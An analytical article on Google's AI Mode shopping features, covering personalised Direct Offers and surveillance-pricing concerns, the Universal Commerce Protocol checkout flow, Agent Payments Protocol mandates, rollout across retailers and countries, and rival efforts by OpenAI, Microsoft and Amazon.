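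Warren overstated one point when she wrote that Google had "admitted" it would use sensitive data to help retailers upsell. The source cited is Google's post on X, which defends upselling but doesn't mention sensitive data in the passages PPC Land quotes. The question about email has become more pressing, though, because since October Google's privacy policy has allowed information from a connected Gmail account to shape ads in AI Mode, which include Direct Offers.

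Upselling differs from surveillance pricing because the price of each product stays the same. *Your Data, Their Profit* (Owens, 2026), testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 4 August, gives the example of the travel site Orbitz, which found that Mac users spent more on hotels and began showing them different, often more expensive, options. Mac users could still book a cheaper hotel, but they had to find it first.

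Megan Gray, a former Federal Trade Commission attorney, has criticized Google's weak ad labels, but she doesn't consider upselling a scandal. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Tools Raise Stakes for 'Surveillance Pricing' Laws* (Swant, 2026), she calls it "a tried-and-true business practice" that predates the internet. She is right that the practice is old, but a shop assistant who recommends a better rug hasn't read the customer's email, and the customer knows that the assistant works for the shop.

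### A discount for some, or a higher price for the rest

Google's defense of Direct Offers depends on the difference between charging some people more and charging some people less. This difference matters because the posted price acts as a ceiling. If one shopper gets an offer and pays $240 for the rug while another pays the full $300, the second shopper can look up the price on the retailer's site and confirm that AI Mode isn't charging more. A hidden surcharge would have no such limit.

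This protection is real, but it covers less than it seems to. In the testimony, Owens imagines a parent who asks Gemini about a child's fever and then orders a thermometer. The AI could recognize the urgency and charge the parent more. Under Google's rule, a retailer couldn't show the parent a price above the one on its site. But software that reserves discounts for people who need persuading would give this parent none, while someone idly comparing thermometers got 20% off. In the rug example, that is exactly the selection that earned the retailer the most. (Google's limits on ads about sensitive subjects might keep offers out of a conversation about a sick child, but they would not help someone with a broken boiler.)

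The retailer can also raise the ceiling. Suppose ten shoppers would pay up to $330 for the rug and eight would pay up to $300, and the retailer's cost is still $180. If it has to charge everyone the same price, the retailer does best at $300, selling 18 rugs for a profit of $2,160. At $330 it would sell ten and make $1,500. If Google's software can identify the eight, the retailer can post $330 for everyone and offer those eight $30 off, for a profit of $2,460. The eight pay what they would have paid before and the other ten pay $30 more, even though no shopper sees a price on Google above the one on the retailer's site.

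Real shops would find this difficult because the software would have to identify the right shoppers almost perfectly, and a competitor could sell the same rug for $300 in the same AI Mode panel. There is no public evidence that any retailer in the pilot has tried it. Still, Google's statement that a Direct Offer can't raise prices is true only of the offer itself, since discounts aimed at individuals can give a retailer a reason to raise the price for everyone else.

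Some people dislike the practice even when it lowers prices. In a May 2026 poll that Owens cited, 72% of Americans said they would accept smaller average discounts rather than give up personal data for pricing. Groundwork ran the poll with the polling firm Data for Progress, so one side of the dispute helped shape the questions. People's answers about privacy also may not match what they do when a shop offers them $60.

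### What Google's rules settle

| Question | Google's public answer |
|---|---|
| Can a merchant show a higher price on Google than on its own site? | No |
| Can a Direct Offer raise a price? | No |
| Can Gemini make up a discount? | No, the retailer supplies the offers |
| Can Business Agent change a price for one person? | No |
| Which data decide who gets an offer? | Intent and "market context", no full list |
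| Will shoppers learn why they did or didn't get one? | None found |
| Can a retailer charge different people different prices on its own site? | The rule on matching prices doesn't address this |
| Can AI Mode suggest a more expensive product based on personal context? | Planned for UCP, and Google defends upselling |

Google has given definite answers about product prices, but most of the questions it has left open are about how it chooses which shoppers get an offer. Swant noted in January that Google had not explained what data determine who is eligible. Owens objected in August that even the definite answers are only a platform's own rules, and that because retailers are Google's paying customers, such a rule is "not a protection consumers can rely on". Google can change its rules, and it hasn't shown how it enforces the one on prices. But it can compare the price in a retailer's feed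 with the price on the retailer's site, so a breach should be easy to detect unless the site shows different prices to different visitors.

Loyalty discounts also depend on who the shopper is, but they raise fewer of these problems because members have signed up and know why they pay less. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Merchant Center Loyalty Customer Match Expands To AI Mode* that in early October Google added AI Mode and Gemini to its documentation for a feature that lets retailers recognize their loyalty members. A federal bill from Senator Ruben Gallego and two colleagues would ban prices based on surveillance data but allow loyalty discounts. A Direct Offer falls somewhere between the two, since it lowers the price but the shopper hasn't joined anything.

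State laws don't clearly resolve this either. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. The law's sponsor, State Senator Rachel May, didn't tell Swant how it applies to features like Google's. If the price of the $240 rug counts as set with personal data, it isn't clear whether the retailer, which set the discount, or Google, which chose the shopper, should disclose that. In July 2026, New Jersey banned retailers from using personal data to set individual prices for groceries and other household essentials, but that ban probably wouldn't cover the rug.

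## How a purchase is completed inside AI Mode

Checkout in AI Mode uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google launched in January 2026. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and other companies to replace what UCP's documentation calls "custom, one-off integrations". Without a shared standard, every AI service would need a separate connection to every shop. For example, if there were ten services and 1,000 shops, they would need 10,000 connections. If they all used UCP, each company would build its own side once, for a total of 1,010 implementations.

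A purchase through UCP has four participants: the AI service, the shop, the company that stores the shopper's payment details, and the payment processor that charges the card. In AI Mode, Google runs the AI service and also stores the shopper's card and address in Google Wallet.

### What the shop publishes

Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, a guide for retailers' programmers, follows an order for a $100 pair of running shoes and a $25 T-shirt.

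Before anyone can place such an order, the shop publishes a file at a standard address on its website. The file lists the payment methods the shop accepts and the UCP features it supports, such as checkout, delivery options and discount codes. Google has a similar file. The shop compares the two and uses only the features that appear in both, in the newest version they share. Google's guide uses the April 2026 version. A newer one came out in August, and Shopify storefronts already support it. A shop that supports both versions can still sell through a service that uses only the older one.

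Under the standard, any AI service that publishes such a file can approach any shop without registering first, but Google limits which shops can sell in AI Mode. A shop needs a Merchant Center account in good standing and products approved for free listings, according to Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account*. It must also mark each product as eligible for checkout, because Google treats unmarked products as ineligible. In May 2026, Google was still admitting only selected merchants, who applied through a form.

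### From "Buy now" to a total

When the shopper clicks "Buy now", Google opens a checkout session with the shop. It sends the shop the product numbers, the quantities and a partial address (city, state and ZIP code).

The shop replies with prices and a list of what it still needs. This is a shortened version of the reply, with simplified field names and amounts in cents:

```
{
  "status": "incomplete",
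  "totals": {
    "products": 12500,
    "fees": 549,
    "ground_shipping": 500,
    "estimated_tax": 1050,
    "total": 14599
  },
  "still_needed": ["buyer details", "street address"]
}
```

The shop has added $5.49 in fees, $5 for shipping and an estimated $10.50 in tax, for a total of $145.99. It also offers express delivery for $15. The shop calculates all these amounts, and Google displays them.

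If the shopper then changes the delivery address to Mountain View, Google sends the new city and ZIP code, and the shop recalculates the order. Ground shipping rises to $6 and tax to $11.20, so the total is now $147.69.

An AI agent (software that can take actions for a person) can help early in a purchase, for example by adding products to the order, but it has no role in the final steps. Google's *Native checkout* says that once the shopper decides to check out, the agent hands the session to an ordinary Google screen, where the shopper enters delivery and payment details and submits the order. Google's stated reason is "determinism". Ordinary software follows fixed rules, whereas a language model might misread an address or order two pairs of shoes instead of one.

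### Confirmation and payment

The shopper confirms by clicking "Pay with GPay", and two exchanges follow.

Google first sends the shop the full order, now including the buyer's name, email address, phone number and street address. The shop recalculates the total and, if it has everything it needs, marks the session as ready. In Google's example, the total is still $147.69. A full address could change the tax, in which case Google would presumably have to show the buyer the new total and ask again.

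Google then sends the shop a payment token, which stands in for the card details. The shop checks that the token came through the payment method it set up, then passes it to its payment processor, such as Stripe or Adyen, which charges the card. The shop never has to handle the card number, and UCP's *Checkout Capability* confirms that it doesn't need to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, to accept cards this way. A shop that processes cards itself has to set up encryption and give Google evidence that it complies.

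The token hides the card number from the shop. According to Google, the checkout uses the standard number of the card the shopper saved in Google Wallet, not a disposable one.

If the payment succeeds, the shop returns an order number and a link to the order on its website. Google shows a "Thank You" page, and the shop must send a confirmation email. Google expects at least half of these final requests to finish within six seconds and 95% within ten.

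Throughout the process, the shop reports the session's state, which tells Google what to do next. UCP defines six states:

| State | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Something is missing or wrong | Google sends the missing details |
| `requires_escalation` | The shop needs the shopper to do something on its site | Google gives the shopper a link |
| `ready_for_complete` | The shop has all it needs | Google can place the order |
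| `complete_in_progress` | The shop has accepted the request and is processing it | Google waits and checks again |
| `completed` | The order exists | The session can no longer change |
| `canceled` | The session is invalid or has expired | The shopper starts again |

A session expires after six hours unless the shop sets a different limit.

### Delivery and returns

After the sale, the shop has to tell Google when it confirms the order, when the goods ship and when they arrive. The shipping update must include a tracking number and a link. Google uses these updates to fill in the shopper's "My orders" page, as Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* explains.

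The shop is also the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, including refunds and tax. If the T-shirt doesn't fit, the shopper returns it to the shop, and the shop, rather than Google, decides under its own policy whether to refund the money. If the shop issues a refund, it reports the return and the refund to Google, which moves the T-shirt to a separate section of "My orders" and leaves the shoes where they were.

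A shopper who stays on Google's pages throughout could easily think that Google is the seller. Google's requirements make this mistake somewhat less likely. The shop must supply a return policy that states the cost of a return and the time limit, and the checkout screen refers to this policy. The confirmation page has a "Contact Merchant" link, for which the shop must provide a phone number, an email address or a customer service page.

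### What the shop and Google learn

| Information | Shop | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Products, quantities and total | Yes | Yes |
| City, state and ZIP code | From "Buy now" | Yes |
| Name, email, phone and street address | After the shopper clicks to pay | Yes |
| Card number | No, if it uses a payment processor | Yes, in Google Wallet |
| Card type and last four digits | Yes | Yes |
| Shopper's IP address | Yes | Yes |
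| The conversation in AI Mode | Not in Google's sample messages | Yes |
| Shipping, delivery, returns and refunds | Yes | Yes, from the shop |

Google tells retailers that they keep all of their "customer data and relationships". This is accurate for the order itself. The shop gets the buyer's contact details and can look up the order in its own system, as it would after a sale on its website.

But the claim leaves out two changes. First, the shop doesn't see how the shopper reached the decision. On its own site, it could partly infer this from the pages the person viewed, but in AI Mode that information is in the shopper's conversation with Google, which the shop doesn't have. Second, Google receives a fairly complete record of the purchase, including whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer returned them. Many retailers already send Google some sales data to measure their ads, but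 delivery and return updates go further than a report of a sale.

UCP also has an optional field for campaign identifiers and click IDs, codes that could let a shop see which ad led to an order. This could partly make up for the lack of separate reports on AI Mode ads, but Google's sample orders don't use the field.

### Native, embedded and the shop's own cart

The order for shoes and a T-shirt used native checkout, Google's default. The shopper sees Google's screens, while the shop's computers supply the prices and process the order.

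Some shops have checkouts too complicated for this arrangement, or want to keep their own design. Google's *Embedded checkout* describes an alternative in which the shop's checkout page appears in a frame within Google's page. If the shop lets Google handle a task, such as choosing a saved address or card, it must hide its own fields for that task. Google releases the payment token only in response to a shopper's action, such as a click, so the shop's page can't request payment by itself. The shop must also remove links that lead out of the checkout, such as "Continue Shopping", though it can still send the shopper to a bank's identity check.

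The frame runs in a temporary private session, so a shopper who is normally logged in to the shop's site probably won't be logged in there. Embedded checkout is open only to merchants that Google approves. Google says native checkout will "unlock full agentic potential" as UCP develops, so a shop that chooses embedded checkout for its flexibility may have to wait longer for new features.

In a simpler arrangement, the shopper fills a cart on Google and pays on the shop's website. Google's *How to start UCP integration in Merchant Center* calls this a "fast-track" option because the shop doesn't have to supply product warnings or customer support details. Once a shop supports cart transfer, Google includes its approved products unless the shop excludes them. For native checkout, the shop must opt in before Google includes any product. This difference is sensible because a shopper who pays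 on the shop's site sees its warnings and terms before paying.

### Linked accounts

People can check out as guests, and a shop that doesn't offer account linking has to allow this. Search Engine Journal reported that customers who link an existing account can keep their member discounts and free shipping in AI Mode.

To link an account, the shopper consents and the shop gives Google a digital key for that account. Google never receives the shopper's password. Google's *Identity linking* recommends an additional method that lets shoppers link an account, or create one from their Google profile, without leaving Google.

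UCP's *Identity Linking* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Anyone can browse a public catalog. An AI service that identifies itself to the shop can create a cart and check out as a guest. With a linked account, it can also access the shopper's saved addresses, full order history and personalized prices.

Google tells shops to ask for consent on one screen, with wording such as "Allow Google to manage your checkout sessions". This wording is easier to read than a list of technical permissions, but the consent covers creating, changing, completing and canceling orders. A shopper who wants only the member discount has to agree to all four.

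Google's rule on matching prices also protects shoppers less when prices are personalized, because a shop could comply by showing a logged-in customer the same personal price on Google and on its own site.

### Where a purchase can fail

The simplest problem is an item being out of stock. If every item is out of stock, the shop refuses to open a session and can send a link to its website. If only the T-shirt is out of stock, the shop can report an error that Google can resolve, for instance by offering to remove the T-shirt from the order.

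The price a shop sets for the session may also differ from the one in its product feed if the feed is a few hours old. Incomplete data on sizes or colors can cause a similar mismatch, and Google's automated checks may then hide the checkout button.

Google excludes many products from the checkout altogether:

| Excluded products | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Engraved or monogrammed goods | The buyer has to make design choices |
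| Subscriptions and compulsory payment plans | Payment continues after the order |
| Used, refurbished and "final sale" goods | Their condition or return terms need more explanation |
| Pre-orders | The shop can't deliver yet |
| Goods sold with installation or a warranty contract | The buyer needs a further agreement |
| Goods that need freight delivery | Standard shipping charges don't apply |
| Alcohol and tobacco | The seller has to check the buyer's age |

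(Google lists the products but mostly not the reasons, which are inferences.)

Other orders start normally and then need a step that Google's screen can't handle. In one example from UCP, the order is incomplete until the shopper chooses a delivery window. In another, the order is complete, but the shop requires extra verification for purchases over $500. In both cases the session changes to `requires_escalation`, and the shopper follows a link to finish on the shop's site. Google should first fix simpler errors, such as a badly formatted phone number. UCP recommends but doesn't require that the link preserve the order so that the shopper doesn't have to start again.

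Safety warnings may also make a handoff necessary. A shop can specify that an allergy warning must stay visible beside the food it concerns. If an AI service can't display the warning that way, it has to send the shopper to the shop's site.

UCP also covers misunderstandings about quantity. If an AI service orders 2.75 pounds of metal fasteners from a supplier that sells them by the kilogram, the supplier must either reject the quantity or convert it to 1.25 kg and show a warning.

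If the connection fails just after the shopper pays, sending the order again might charge the card twice. UCP therefore bars the AI service from starting a second order request while the shop is processing the first, with a narrow exception for recovering a lost reply. The service instead asks for the session's current state, and it can't treat the order as canceled until the shop confirms the cancellation.

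Google expects a shop's systems to be available at least 95% of the time for each type of request, which is a fairly lenient target. An order needs at least three requests, to open the session, add the buyer's details and pay. If a shop only just met the target and failures were independent, about one order in seven would hit an error. Google can repeat some failed requests, though, and most shops presumably do better than the minimum.

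### Fraud and disputed orders

Google leaves fraud decisions to the shop but sends information to help. Along with the payment token, it sends an identifier for the buyer and the buyer's IP address. The message also has fields for the results of checks on the billing address and the card's security code, and for whether the bank authenticated the buyer. Those result fields are empty in Google's sample message. This may just be how Google wrote the example, but a shop that received a message like it would have little information for judging whether the order was fraudulent. The shop also couldn't watch for suspicious behavior on its own pages, as it might with an ordinary visitor.

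If a customer later tells the bank that they never bought the shoes, the shop has to respond, since it is the merchant of record and would normally bear the loss. It can show that it received a valid token and shipped the shoes to the address in the order. But the buyer confirmed the purchase on Google's screen, so Google has the best evidence of what the buyer saw and clicked. Google recommends but does not require that shops report disputes to it.

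### When an agent buys with prior permission

In every purchase described so far, the shopper sees the finished order and confirms it. An agent could also buy something later, when the shopper is absent, with permission given in advance. UCP allows this only if the shop and the AI service both support the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for recording what a person has authorized an agent to buy.

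Google's native checkout doesn't appear to work this way at present. Its sample orders list the checkout and delivery features but not AP2, and the shopper clicks to pay. (Google also has a feature called "agentic checkout", which buys goods on the shop's own website at the customer's direction. Despite the name, Google distinguishes it from checkout through UCP.)

Google developed AP2 and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, a related standard from Mastercard. At the same time, Google released version 0.2 of AP2, which added support for purchases made while the person is absent, such as when an agent buys tickets for a limited run the moment they go on sale.

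AP2 records permission in digitally signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open, which sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which approves one finished order at a specific price.

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate* contain matching examples about a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The shopper's permission has these limits:

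| Limit | In the example | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One pair of a particular sneaker, women's size 9 | The shop |
| Seller | One named shop | The shop and the payment companies |
| Price | No more than $200 | The payment companies |
| Time | One hour | The shop and the payment companies |

The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. The shopper reads and approves them on a screen that ordinary software controls, because AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run this step.
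2. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The shop sends the finished order with its own digital signature, which commits it to the price and terms.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. They include a code calculated from the shop's signed order, so any change to the price or product would produce a different code.
4. The company that holds the shopper's card details, and in some cases the card network, check the payment mandate against the shopper's limits. If it passes, they release the payment details.
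5. The shop checks that the product and seller match the shopper's permission, and its processor takes the payment. Both issue signed receipts.

The payment companies would have rejected the purchase if the shop had asked for $210, and the shop would have rejected it if the agent had chosen silver sneakers. The agent can't approve several orders at once under the same permission, because it must receive a rejection before it tries again.

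Shoppers can set other limits, such as a choice of cards, a range of dates, or a total budget for repeated purchases. For example, someone could authorize an agent to buy coffee once a month, up to twelve times, for no more than $300 in total.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also covers purchases that the shopper confirms in person. The shopper then approves closed mandates for the finished order, and no open mandates are needed. The signatures would prevent the shop from changing the price between confirmation and payment, and stop anyone from reusing the payment approval for another order. But they add less here than when the shopper is absent, and according to the standard, a traditional checkout can often do the same job.

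Once a shop and an AI service agree to use AP2 for an order, neither can switch back to the ordinary process partway through. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the shop to reject the order if it arrives without a checkout mandate. Otherwise, a dishonest agent could avoid the shopper's limits by leaving the mandate out.

### What a mandate can prove

A mandate's value as evidence depends partly on who signed it. UCP allows two methods. In one, the shopper's digital wallet signs with a key connected to a credential that a bank or card network issued. In the other, the AI service signs on the shopper's behalf after obtaining consent, and the shop trusts that it did so. The second method is probably easier for shoppers, but if Google signed for a shopper who later denied agreeing, the signature would prove only that Google had reported the shopper's consent.

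A mandate also can't show that the agent gave good advice. The shopper in the example approved a particular sneaker at up to $200, and every signature would be valid even if the agent had recommended it over a better pair at $120. AP2 can keep an agent within its permission, but the agent can still steer the shopper toward a particular product before getting that permission.

A shop that knew the shopper would pay up to $200 might raise a $180 price to $199, so it matters whether the shop can see the shopper's price limit. AP2's documentation lists the payment companies, but not the shop, as recipients of the payment mandate, which contains the limit. In UCP, however, the shop receives the mandate inside the payment token and passes the token on to the processor, so the limit stays hidden from the shop only if the shop can't read the token's contents.

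Some details of AP2 are still inconsistent. The standard defines price limits in cents, so $200 should appear as 20,000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote the limit in dollars could set it a hundred times too low.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can show what the shopper authorized, what the shop offered and what each party accepted. This is better evidence than a shop has after an ordinary online sale. But AP2 doesn't specify how a bank should weigh these records, how long anyone must keep them, or how the parties should retrieve them. It also has no automatic way to request the checkout mandate from the shop or the agent.

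## Which shops and countries have it, and whether shoppers use it

Google's checkout began in February 2026 with two US retailers, Etsy and Wayfair. By early December, several of the largest US retailers had joined, and Google had opened the checkout to a few shops abroad. Google doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people buy this way.

### The US shops

In February, Google described checkout for Shopify, Target and Walmart as "coming soon". On 20 May, it again used the word "soon" in *How we’re helping retailers thrive with new Universal Commerce Protocol features* (2026), this time for new checkout features at Target, Walmart, Wayfair, Nike, Sephora, Ulta Beauty and Shopify merchants such as Fenty. These features were part of Universal Cart, which holds products from several retailers at once. The list included Wayfair, whose goods people had already been buying in AI Mode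 for three months, so the May wording doesn't prove that Target and Walmart had no checkout by then.

The first firm evidence for both came on 15 October, when Google began rolling out Universal Cart in the US. *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google named the same six retailers "and many Shopify merchants" as places to try the simplified checkout. In Google's example, a shopper saves a Steve Madden handbag in AI Mode, adds a Quince sweater in the Gemini app and later finds both in the cart. Google notifies the shopper if a saved item's price drops, and suggests promo codes and the payment card with the best perks. The shopper then pays with Google Pay or moves the items to the shop's own cart. Google didn't list which shops support which option, so Walmart's inclusion doesn't quite prove that people can pay for its goods on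 Google.

The cart was not ready by summer, as Google had promised. Google had also said the cart would come to YouTube and Gmail later, but in October it didn't mention either service.

Etsy wasn't among the shops Google named in October, but Google never meant that list to be complete, and there is no sign that Etsy has left.

In March, Shopify said that millions of its merchants could now sell inside AI chats such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), but those shoppers were paying on the merchants' own sites. The number of merchants that take payment on Google is presumably far smaller. Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026) put the number of sites that had adopted the protocol at just 26 in September. That count must leave out most Shopify stores, whose software supports UCP.

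Google still chooses which merchants to admit. In October it began giving US merchants a settings area in Merchant Center where they can select the kinds of checkout they want. Rijo (2026) reports in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that a merchant has to do the programming before Google decides whether to admit it. A shop could therefore pay for the work and not be admitted. Google hasn't said how many merchants it has admitted.

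### Other countries, hotels and food

In May Google said the checkout would reach Canada and Australia "in the coming months" and the UK later. It also promised hotel bookings in AI Mode and food delivery orders in Google Maps. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US* that the roadmap didn't include the European Union.

Direct checkout reached Canada on 4 November, with lululemon, the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart, the department store Simons and some Shopify merchants. Google plans to add loyalty rewards over the following months and to give other Canadian retailers a simpler way to join in 2027, according to Quintet (2026), in *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada*.

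On 1 December, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* that Google had rewritten its help page for shoppers. The page includes India, which wasn't in the May plan, but its lists of countries are inconsistent. One sentence lists retailers in the US, Australia and India. Another also includes Canada and the UK, and limits the feature outside the US to eligible merchants. The first sentence is incomplete, since the feature had been live in Canada for almost a month. The second may mean that the UK has started too, but it names no British shop, and Google doesn't appear to have announced a launch there.

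Shoppers must be signed in, at least 18 and using English. In Canada, the language rule excludes people using French, the main language of Quebec, where Simons has its headquarters.

In this table, "limited" means that Google has opened the checkout to only some of the merchants in a group or country.

| Shop, country or service | State in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Etsy and Wayfair, US | Live | Google's February launch |
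| Target and Walmart, US | Live | Google's October cart launch |
| Nike, Sephora and Ulta Beauty, US | Live | Google's October cart launch |
| Shopify merchants, US | Limited | "Many" merchants in October |
| Gap, US | Announced, launch unconfirmed | Gap's statement in March |
| Canada | Limited | Three named retailers and some Shopify merchants |
| Australia and India | Limited | Google's help page, which names no shops |
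| UK | Unclear, limited at most | One sentence on the help page |
| Hotels in AI Mode | Only announced | Google's May plans |
| Food delivery in Google Maps | Only announced | Google's May plans |
| Universal Cart in YouTube and Gmail | Only announced | Google's May plans |

### What is known about use

Google's May and October announcements don't include the number of orders, the number of buyers or the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who buy). A retailer may have given investors a figure on an earnings call, but the press coverage of these launches doesn't include one.

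For the Canadian launch, Google presented a survey it had conducted in October with the polling company Angus Reid. Of the 1,057 Canadians surveyed, 59% of holiday shoppers said they planned to use an AI tool to help them shop (Toneguzzi, 2026, *Google expands AI-powered shopping and direct checkout to Canadian consumers*). That figure would include someone who planned to ask ChatGPT for gift ideas and then buy in a store. Google's checkout wasn't yet open in Canada at the time, so the survey doesn't measure purchases through it.

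There is better evidence that AI services send retailers customers who buy on the retailers' own websites. The software company Adobe estimated that visits to retail sites from AI sources rose 693% in the 2025 holiday season compared with a year earlier, according to TechInformed. Salesforce, another software company, found that visitors from services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity bought nine times as often as visitors from social media, though people on social media are mostly not shopping. If anything, these figures support sending shoppers to the retailer's site.

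Even if Google published the total number of orders placed through UCP, it would be hard to tell how many came from AI Mode. The Gemini app has had the same checkout since February, and Google extended it to ordinary search results in May, so AI Mode could account for very few of the orders.

### What a retailer gains and gives up

Google argues to retailers that shoppers give up when buying takes too many steps. It tells merchants that paying with saved details "may help boost confidence and reduce cart abandonment", but gives no measurements. The idea is plausible, especially for a shopper on a phone who has never bought from the shop and would otherwise have to type in an address and card number.

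But the shop loses a visit, and visitors often buy more than they came for. Suppose 1,000 people find a frying pan in AI Mode (the numbers are invented). If the shop sends them all to its own site, 30 buy the pan. The shop makes $20 on each pan and an average of $4 more per buyer because some add a lid or a spatula, so its profit is $720. If it instead sells the pan alone through Google's checkout, it needs 36 orders to make the same profit.

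| Where people pay | Orders | Profit per order | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's site | 30 | $24 | $720 |
| Google, a few more buyers | 33 | $20 | $660 |
| Google, break-even | 36 | $20 | $720 |
| Google, half as many buyers again | 45 | $20 | $900 |

In this example, the checkout has to raise sales by a fifth before the shop gains anything. The required increase is smaller for a shop that sells mostly single items, such as sofas, and larger for a supermarket. Universal Cart can hold several products, so shoppers may still buy some add-ons, but the shop no longer designs the page that would suggest them.

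A shop can let people check out either on Google or on its own site. Google's mock-up of the cart has a "Buy now" button and, below it, a button for checking out on the retailer's site. The shop then loses add-on sales only from people who would have bought on its site but pay on Google instead.

The example also leaves out later sales. The shop can still contact people who bought through Google, but it may have a harder time reaching those who didn't. Retailers commonly show ads to people who left something in a cart, which is called retargeting. MediaPost's *Google Unveils 'Universal' Cart, Turns Web Into Marketplace* (2026) warns that Google's cart changes this "in several major ways". If a shopper leaves the pan in Universal Cart, Google can send them a notice when the price drops, but the shop may never learn that they were interested and might have to buy another ad to reach them.

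Some shops may join mainly because their competitors have. If two shops sell the same pan at the same price and only one has a "Buy now" button, that shop will probably win some of the other's customers. Once both have the button, the advantage disappears, but both lose visits to their own websites. I expect this pressure to be strongest on retailers that sell other companies' brands and weakest on retailers such as Gap, whose products nobody else stocks.

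Gap was among the first retailers to commit, saying in March that people would be able to buy its products directly in Gemini and Google's AI search. Axios contrasted it with Walmart, which was moving shoppers from AI chats to its own checkout. Retailers don't keep strictly to one approach, though. Sephora launched an app inside ChatGPT that month, with payment to come later, and by October both Sephora and Walmart were in Google's cart.

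### Whether Google takes a commission

Nobody outside Google and its partners seems to know what merchants pay or agree to. Rijo noted in October that Google's launch post didn't include this information. Google's help page for retailers covers card numbers, encryption and account settings without mentioning a fee on sales, which is mild evidence that there isn't one. But Google has chosen which merchants can take part, and it may have private terms with them.

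The payment goes through the shop's own processor, so Google would probably have to bill for a commission separately. Google could also profit without a commission, because shops can afford to bid more for ad clicks when more of them lead to sales. If a shop makes $20 on a pan and 3% of the people who click its ad buy the pan, a click is worth at most 60 cents to the shop. If an easier checkout raises that share to 4%, a click is worth up to 80 cents.

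OpenAI was more open about fees. When Walmart agreed to sell through ChatGPT, Total Retail's *Walmart Teams With OpenAI for Direct Purchases Within ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had said it would charge companies a fee for each transaction, although Walmart didn't disclose its terms.

### OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI tried the same idea before Google. On 29 September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Shoppers could buy only one item per order. At the same time, OpenAI published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard developed with the payments company Stripe.

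OpenAI also disclosed that when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT's choice of which to show depended partly on "whether Instant Checkout is enabled", according to Fortune (2025). Price, availability and quality counted too. A shop that refused the checkout could therefore become harder to find. Rijo points out that Google hasn't explained how it ranks shops in Universal Cart.

Walmart joined within weeks, announcing on 14 October that customers could "simply chat and buy" (Walmart, 2025). From November it offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, told WIRED that people who could buy inside ChatGPT bought at a third of the rate of people who clicked through to Walmart's website. According to Goodwin's Search Engine Land article, *Walmart*, Danker called the experience "unsatisfying" and said Walmart was moving away from it.

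OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout in the same month. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 24 March, it wrote that the first version had been less flexible than it wanted, and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products. TechInformed found that OpenAI's technical documents still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners.

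ACP is still in use, but retailers now use it mainly to send ChatGPT their product data and promotions. Target, Sephora, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair were among those doing so by March. Several of these companies also sell through Google, so retailers are evidently willing to use both standards. Stripe, which helped create ACP, has also joined the council that oversees UCP.

Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with a ChatGPT app built around Sparky, its own AI assistant. Shoppers log in to Walmart, keep one cart across both services and pay Walmart directly. Goodwin reported that a similar arrangement would come to Gemini in April.

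Danker still thinks ChatGPT can bring Walmart extra sales. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, he said that the two things people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported. He said that someone who has just started a GLP-1 drug (a class of medicines used for diabetes and weight loss) asks ChatGPT what to know about it, and the conversation leads to supplements. He contrasted this with what people buy in Walmart's own app. His explanation is plausible, but selling different products doesn't necessarily mean extra sales, because the same person might have bought the supplements at a Walmart store a week later.

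On 13 November 2026 OpenAI returned to payments with a different design. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets an AI agent pay without seeing the card details, with a security check for every purchase. Businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems, provided they don't block the agent by mistake. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US can use the wallet, so it will be a while before it can be compared with Google.

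### Amazon and Microsoft

On 8 January 2026, three days before Google launched UCP, Microsoft introduced Copilot Checkout for purchases in its Copilot chatbot. Microsoft joined UCP's council in April, so it now has a say in a competitor's standard while running its own service.

Amazon joined the council on the same day, which was more surprising because eight months earlier it had blocked software from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that reads websites automatically. In September 2026, five months after Amazon joined, Meta's AI service Muse was still blocked when it tried to complete purchases on Amazon, according to Quintet. Amazon also isn't among the retailers Google has named for its checkout. It has more to lose than most shops, because people already start their searches on Amazon and it sells advertising there. Its council seat lets it follow and influence the standard without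 selling products through it.

### What Walmart's result suggests about Google

Walmart's figure is the only public conversion rate of this kind from a large retailer in the sources discussed here, and it may not apply to Google. If it did, the frying pan example would produce ten orders, a third of the usual number, and profit would fall from $720 to $200. No plausible saving on add-ons or advertising would make up for that loss.

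I don't think Walmart's figure transfers directly, partly because Walmart doesn't seem to have assigned shoppers to the two routes at random. People who clicked through to its website may have been more determined to buy, or may have been looking at different products, since Instant Checkout covered only part of Walmart's range. The published accounts also give the ratio without the rates behind it.

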